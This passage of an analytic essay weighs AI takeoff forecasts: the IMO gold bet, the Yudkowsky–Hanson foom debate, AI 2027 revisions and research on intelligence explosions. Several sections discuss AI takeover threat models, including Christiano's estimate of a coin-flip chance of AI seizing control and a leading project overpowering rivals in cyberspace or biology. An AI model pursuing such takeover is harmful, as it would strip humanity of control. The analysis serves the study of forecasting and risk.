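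The score is sensitive to small choices. Early in the conversation Christiano had said less than 4%, which would have given Yudkowsky at least two bits. Christiano invited him to state a figure above 16% to raise the stakes, but eventually treated the prediction as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal was unlikely. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten him by about three to one, a wider margin than his over Christiano.

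Christiano at first said the result should change how much weight each man's opinion gets. When a reader objected that this was far too much to draw from one question that neither man had studied closely, Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their views very little. He also pointed out that the question was not a random sample of their disagreements, since Yudkowsky had chosen the claim he most disagreed with.

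### Did the bet test continuity?

In 2022 Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, this implies that he gave gold a chance of about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% if it wasn't. So he thought the bet had some bearing on the shape of takeoff. But he said he would update less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

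It takes earlier results as well as the medal date to tell a jump from smooth progress that was faster than expected. In 2024 DeepMind's specialized systems solved four of the six problems, though they took longer than the contest allows. Going from four problems to five in a year doesn't look like a discontinuity, although the systems were too different for the two scores to form a proper trend.

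Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that little could be learned even from the medal because, by bad luck, the problems were either too easy or too hard. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the first five between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, or "brutal", a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. AI had already solved harder problems than the first five, including one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO and one rated 30 from the 2025 US olympiad, a result Google announced in May. Solving the first five therefore couldn't show much new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

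Epoch AI thinks the contest showed that models had become more reliable. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and its five proofs had no gaps, even though no computer can check a proof written in ordinary language. Such reliability could be useful well beyond mathematics.

Yudkowsky's win still counts despite this argument, because the bet measured the medal against what people expected in early 2022, not what they knew in spring 2025, as Epoch AI did. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025. If AI had almost reached gold by the spring, it had already beaten most expectations by then. That supports Yudkowsky on timing but gives him little support on sudden jumps.

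The contest gives even less support to the idea that one project is far ahead. OpenAI and Google solved the same five problems with somewhat different methods, and Harmonic, a smaller company, solved them using formal proofs.

In a November 2026 interview, Christiano said he was generally happy with his past writing on AI, but that he had been most obviously wrong about pace, because things had moved "way faster" than he anticipated.

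### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

Kokotajlo and others published a more detailed takeoff forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over all programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. It included many figures that people could check along the way.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that progress on the measurable predictions in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, takeoff starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

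The figure depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58% to 66% when it combines categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when it counts each prediction separately. AI Futures Project thinks the lower figures are a better guide. One clear mistake was its overestimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. It told a reader that the estimate was too high because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down.

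After grading the scenario, the group kept revising its forecasts:

- April 2026: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- August 2026: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.
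- November 2026: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. A company with such AI would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it.

In the April revision, Kokotajlo changed his judgment of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, lowering it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group also cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

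METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. The group calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

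| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Use the full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

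Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate of one company's speedup during 2026, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR couldn't publish much of the evidence for that estimate. If it is too high, most of the dates in the table are probably too early.

The February date is especially doubtful. When an event was very unlikely under a model, the model's fastest runs may fit it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The predicted date also moved later when they required AI's speedup in May to have been only 1.2-fold. All of them still expected the milestone in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

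Others think this is an overreaction. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, since the laboratories had been describing the same acceleration. He quotes Ryan Greenblatt as expecting only a 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold speedup for the year. But Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Naam reached nearly the opposite verdict on *AI 2027* in the same month. He credits its creators and other forecasters with being "stunningly accurate" in many cases, but thinks the scenario badly overestimates how long a research task AI can do in practice. Both verdicts can be right, because the group was estimating how much AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, while Naam was looking at how long AI can work without human help.

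Crediting the group with predicting 2027 all along would also be misleading. In early 2026, its published median forecasts for an automated coder were later than 2027, and as recently as August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the 2025 scenario will have been closer to the actual date than several of the group's more careful forecasts.

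A similar forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one, which matters for the foom debate, was that open-source models would fade. A forecast can thus be roughly right about the speed of progress but wrong about how widely it spreads.

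### Who won the 2008 debate?

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events since his debate with Hanson had fit his views better than Hanson's. He thought AlphaGo and its successors had surprised people who expected gradual progress, and that those people had found a smooth trend only in hindsight. Christiano replied by offering to bet on "literally anything". Another critic said that claims like Yudkowsky's leave too much room for interpretation unless probabilities are stated in advance. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that critics were happy to hold equally informal predictions against him.

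Yudkowsky's memory of the debate is not always a reliable guide to what he predicted. He later said he had told Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* reports that a search of the debate for words such as "car" and "cortex" didn't turn up this argument. He may have made it somewhere else, but nobody can score it as part of the published debate.

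The review compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by later events. It considers five disagreements fairly clear. Yudkowsky gets two points, for dismissing Cyc and for expecting AI before brain emulations. Hanson gets three, for expecting AI systems to exchange what they had learned, for expecting projects to share better algorithms, and for emphasizing computing power. It concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, but that one could argue for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

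One of several objections from readers was that the review misread Hanson, whose admiration for Cyc suggests he expected intelligence to require a lot of separate engineering for different skills. If so, a language model that learns many subjects with one simple design should have surprised him far more than the score shows. The objection is reasonable because the review counts Cyc as a single point and treats the question of simple architecture as too unclear to score.

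Readers also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about AI systems exchanging knowledge. In Yudkowsky's favor, companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and researchers can't simply combine what two independently trained language models know. Averaging two networks usually works only if they share the early part of their training. Other readers pointed out, in Hanson's favor, that people connect language models to image models and train small models on the output of large ones. Yudkowsky was right if the claim concerns direct exchange of internal concepts, and Hanson was right if it includes any practical way of passing on abilities.

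Another reader imagined sending either modern chips or the paper on transformers back to 2008. He thought the paper would have led to much more progress than the chips, which would favor Yudkowsky. But the transformer's advantage is much smaller in small training runs, so researchers with 2008 computers would have missed most of it. AlexNet showed how far researchers could get with new chips and mostly old methods.

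A few defensible choices are enough to change the winner:

| What one counts | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| The review's five clear disagreements | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with the two about sharing counted as one | 2 | 2 |
| The original five, but "exchange" means merging what separately trained models know | 3 | 2 |
| The original five, plus a point to Yudkowsky for simple, general designs | 3 | 3 |
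| The original five, plus a point to Hanson for progress through many small improvements | 2 | 4 |

Anyone judging Hanson and Yudkowsky could also include forecasts they made outside the debate about when AI would arrive. These would count against Hanson, who in 2019 still put human-level AI at least a century away. They would also count against Yudkowsky if they included his 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021.

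The review also praises Hanson's method of relying on concepts that have already yielded successful predictions. Economics suggested that AI designs would become more alike and that firms would benefit from one another's work. But it didn't help Hanson foresee how soon language models would become useful.

Hanson has not accepted Yudkowsky's claim to have won, and he still objected to foom in 2023. He has a point, because we can't infer what AI would do once it improved itself from AI that people improve. For the same reason, we can't conclude from his successful predictions about today's industry that growth would remain distributed.

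### Has Christiano changed sides?

Christiano's warnings in November 2026 sounded much more like Yudkowsky's than like a defense of gradual progress. In a series of public lectures, he said there was a high risk of AI taking control from humanity within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking for himself.

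His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year doesn't require a discontinuity. Suppose Anthropic's progress, already about twice as fast as before, followed the pattern in his 2018 argument, with the pace doubling each time the company made what used to be a year's progress. The first year's worth would take six months, the second three months, and the third a month and a half. Ten years' worth would take just under twelve months.

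Christiano also expects this to happen through the automation of AI research, the same mechanism he described in 2018. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have outlined much the same future ten years ago, apart from the timing.

Christiano has had to concede more about what the world would look like before superintelligence. *Takeoff speeds* argued that weaker AI would transform the economy first. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would appear in a world economy growing at about 3% a year, which is close to what Yudkowsky described as business as usual until a sharp end. Weaker systems did come first, and they have transformed programming, but they would have had very little time to transform anything else.

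The two men still differ somewhat on locality. Yudkowsky originally expected improvements to stay with the leader. Christiano's scenario is fast, but he worries that other countries could steal a powerful model or the methods for building it. Pausing would then be much harder, because a rival might be just as advanced.

### Specific claims and who can count them

In 2021 Christiano also told Yudkowsky that he thought Yudkowsky was expecting AI too soon, overestimating DeepMind's lead, and giving too little probability to continued growth in spending. Christiano was right about DeepMind and spending, but his view of the timing now looks mistaken. Yudkowsky looks like the better forecaster if only arrival dates count, while Christiano or Hanson looks better on spending, computing power and the number of leading companies.

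| Claim | What happened | Who can fairly count it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an AI olympiad gold by 2025 is at least 16% (Yudkowsky) or 8% (Christiano) | Two companies' models reached gold in July 2025 | Yudkowsky, by one bit |
| The chance of AI solving the hardest olympiad problem is 4% (Christiano) | No AI solved the sixth problem in 2025 | Christiano, but only slightly, since Yudkowsky gave no figure |
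| Cyc is hopeless (Yudkowsky) or promising (Hanson) | Language models far surpassed it | Yudkowsky |
| Brain emulation will probably come before hand-coded AI (Hanson) | AI does paid work, and nobody has emulated a human brain | Yudkowsky, weakly, because both men were very unsure of the dates |
| AI designs will become more alike and improvements will spread (Hanson) | Most leading models use transformers, and open models trail by months | Hanson |
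| A desktop computer from 2008 could run a roughly human-level mind (Yudkowsky) | Progress came with enormous growth in computing power | Hanson on how AI developed; the claim about what is possible remains open |
| DeepMind's lead is smaller than Yudkowsky thinks (Christiano) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all led since | Christiano |
| Yudkowsky expects AI too soon (Christiano) | Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Yudkowsky, so far |
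| Progress in 2025 will match *AI 2027* | It went at about 65% of that pace | People who expected slower progress |
| AI is very unlikely to speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 (AI Futures Project's model) | METR's estimates imply about that speedup at Anthropic | People who expected faster progress, if METR is right |

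## Claims that present evidence cannot test

Almost everything scored so far happened while people were doing most of the AI research. Foom is a claim about what happens after that.

### Evidence that both sides expected

An observation favors one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Yudkowsky expected years of steady, human-driven progress before an AI could sustain its own improvement, and Christiano expected fairly steady progress throughout. Suppose Christiano had given smooth progress up to 2026 a 90% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 85% (neither stated such a figure). Smooth progress would then move the odds by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, in Christiano's favor. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely would now give Christiano's a 51.4% chance of being right.

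The outcome of the olympiad bet changed the odds by a factor of two. It would take about twelve independent observations of the weaker kind to match that. Successive years of smooth progress aren't independent, because whatever kept one year smooth probably kept the next one smooth too.

An observation from the disputed period would be much stronger evidence. Suppose AI had done all AI research for two years and progress was still no faster than in 2026. If a skeptic had given this a 60% chance and Yudkowsky 10%, the odds in favor of the skeptic's view would rise sixfold, from even to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

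### When people leave the loop

Distinguishing between Yudkowsky's, Christiano's and Hanson's views would require knowing the pace of AI progress shortly before and shortly after the last human step in AI research is automated. A jump from 2 to 50 times today's pace would favor Yudkowsky. A rise from 20 to 50 times would favor Christiano, who expects much of the acceleration to come while people and AI still work together. A small rise that then reversed would favor Hanson.

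*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers know about this transition. Its coauthors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Eth and Davidson are also coauthors, so the paper isn't independent of their earlier case for a software intelligence explosion.

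The paper estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In tests on research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. OpenAI would also have to stop using the chips to serve its customers.

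Chan and colleagues argue that such a workforce would matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had only a tenth of their present researchers. But adding millions of researchers may not speed up progress to a similar degree, because they would have to wait for chips, whereas cutting researchers would leave chips idle.

The paper considers five possible obstacles to an explosion:

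| Obstacle | What the paper concludes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion | Whether past returns would continue after full automation |
| Experiments need chips | The evidence is mixed | Whether experiments must grow along with the largest models |
| Training needs data | Varies by field, with programming easier than biology | How widely models can learn from checking their own attempts |
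| Some tasks resist automation | Needn't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | Which tasks these will be |
| Training runs take months | There is no direct evidence | How far companies can improve a model without training a new one |

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's help with research hasn't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it. They say only that an explosion could happen. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, an Axios report on their paper, writes that self-improving models "will" create one, but later says, accurately, that Chan and colleagues consider it far from certain.

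### Whether returns last

A software intelligence explosion requires r to stay above 1 over many doublings of efficiency. Eth and Davidson think r could stay above 1 for that long, while Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent it.

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if past returns continued after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. They average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

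The value of λ is odd, since it is usually assumed to be at most 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to almost two years. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Their 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which the process fizzles.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also leaves the question open. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and the speed of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty.

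Better historical data could narrow these ranges but couldn't show how long the returns would last. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows whether that would take five doublings or fifty. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure how long each successive doubling takes while the supply of chips stays roughly constant.

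Even that observation might come late. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens. The observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate or speeding up as they would at r = 1.39, and knows the starting rate and exactly how large the speedup would be. If progress really is accelerating, the time needed to decide with a 5% risk of error depends on the size of each improvement:

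| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

"Time left" means the time until progress becomes infinite in the model, so these figures aren't forecasts. They show that an explosion made of a few large advances is much harder to recognize in time than one made of many small ones. In the third row, by the time the observer can recognize the explosion, improvements are arriving about eleven times as fast as at the start.

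Real observers face a harder task because they can't count improvements reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Li and colleagues, it withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

A long wait wouldn't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues assumed a plausible distribution over one of the published ranges for r. Under that assumption, even when r was above 1, the explosion had a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten.

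### A sharp threshold in generality

Byrnes's scenario depends on a new, more brain-like design, while Christiano expects the first versions of any general design to be weak. The first year of a design that learns in a fundamentally different way from language models would test these views. If Byrnes is right, its abilities in many unrelated fields would rise sharply at the same time, without a large increase in computing power.

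Language models can't provide this test, and their abilities are still very uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but also that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

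Byrnes's claim has no deadline, so each year without a new design is only slight evidence against it. Automated researchers would provide stronger evidence if they tried a great many alternative designs over several years and found none that behaved this way.

### Whether a lead becomes decisive

Yudkowsky claims that the leading project would outgrow everyone else, and Hanson disputes this. The claim involves two predictions. The first, which Ord also thinks likely, is that self-improvement would widen the leader's advantage in ability. The second is that a wide enough advantage would let the leader overpower everyone else, and there is even less evidence for that.

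Chan and colleagues argue that the checks governments and companies place on one another work only while nobody can vastly outthink the rest. They worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But they think attackers and defenders there might keep pace, because AI could speed up both. Biology looks worse for defenders. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

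A lead could therefore be decisive in one field and not in another. Researchers could get some evidence now by having the newest model attack a simulated network that a two-year-old model defends. If progress were six times as fast, a four-month lead would produce the same gap as two years of progress at the current rate. But the result wouldn't show how a real government would respond, or whether the follower would steal the leader's model first.

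### Decades of technology in weeks

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario is faster still. But Chan and colleagues say that even AI with greater general abilities than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

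Suppose people would need 30 years to develop some technology, and AI does all the thinking instantly. If laboratory work and manufacturing take up a tenth of that time, the project still lasts three years. To finish in ten weeks, AI would have to cut the physical work to about 0.6% of the original 30 years. If custom proteins arrive 72 hours after each order, as Yudkowsky supposes, ten weeks allow about 23 rounds of trial and error, and fewer if the experiments themselves take time. Succeeding in so few rounds would require a very capable AI, and his critics think even such an AI would get unexpected results more often than he assumes.

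*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues for the critics' position. It assumes that experimental verification is the bottleneck and derives a limit on how much intelligence alone can speed up progress. It supports the limit with simulations, which can confirm the mathematics but not the assumption that experiments are so hard to avoid.

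Mathematical proofs, AI's most impressive results so far, provide little evidence about how much physical experimentation AI would need, because they require no laboratory. A more useful measure would be the number of physical experiments AI needs to develop a new material or drug, relative to the number human teams need. If that ratio fell a hundredfold as models improved, Yudkowsky's scenario would look much more plausible.

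### Forecasts that people act on

Predictions with dates are easier to test. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. If this happens, the odds between their views shift by at least 2.5 to 1 toward Kokotajlo; otherwise, they shift by at least 1.6 to 1 toward Erdil. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

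In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that some people will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that anyone who took rapid progress seriously was wrong. He thinks those who took it seriously should then lose some credibility, but not much. The arithmetic supports him, since a loss by a factor of 1.6 matters but falls far short of a refutation.

Deliberate slowdowns make even forecasts with specific dates harder to score. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applies only if nobody slows down, as does the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. If companies do slow down, a late arrival wouldn't show that either forecast was wrong.

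Some AI training has already slowed. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its own for several weeks. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

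At 14 ECI points a year, even a complete halt for two weeks would leave scores only about half a point lower than otherwise, too little to notice. A six-month halt would leave them seven points lower, and on a chart it would look much like diminishing returns. If companies only delayed their releases, public scores would flatten while internal progress continued.

A shared measure might help. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved over time and has proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone can judge the pace. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The figures are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text and split it into tokens the same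 way. They also don't measure what models learn later by trial and error.

### Evidence inside the companies

Much of the evidence that could test these claims is confidential. Publishing it might not be enough to settle them, because METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so AI could take over much of their research without outsiders noticing. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest standard reports on AI's share of research contributions, on algorithmic efficiency, and on how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. The spending figures would be especially useful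 for estimating whether a shortage of chips could stop an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu had to study that question without such figures.
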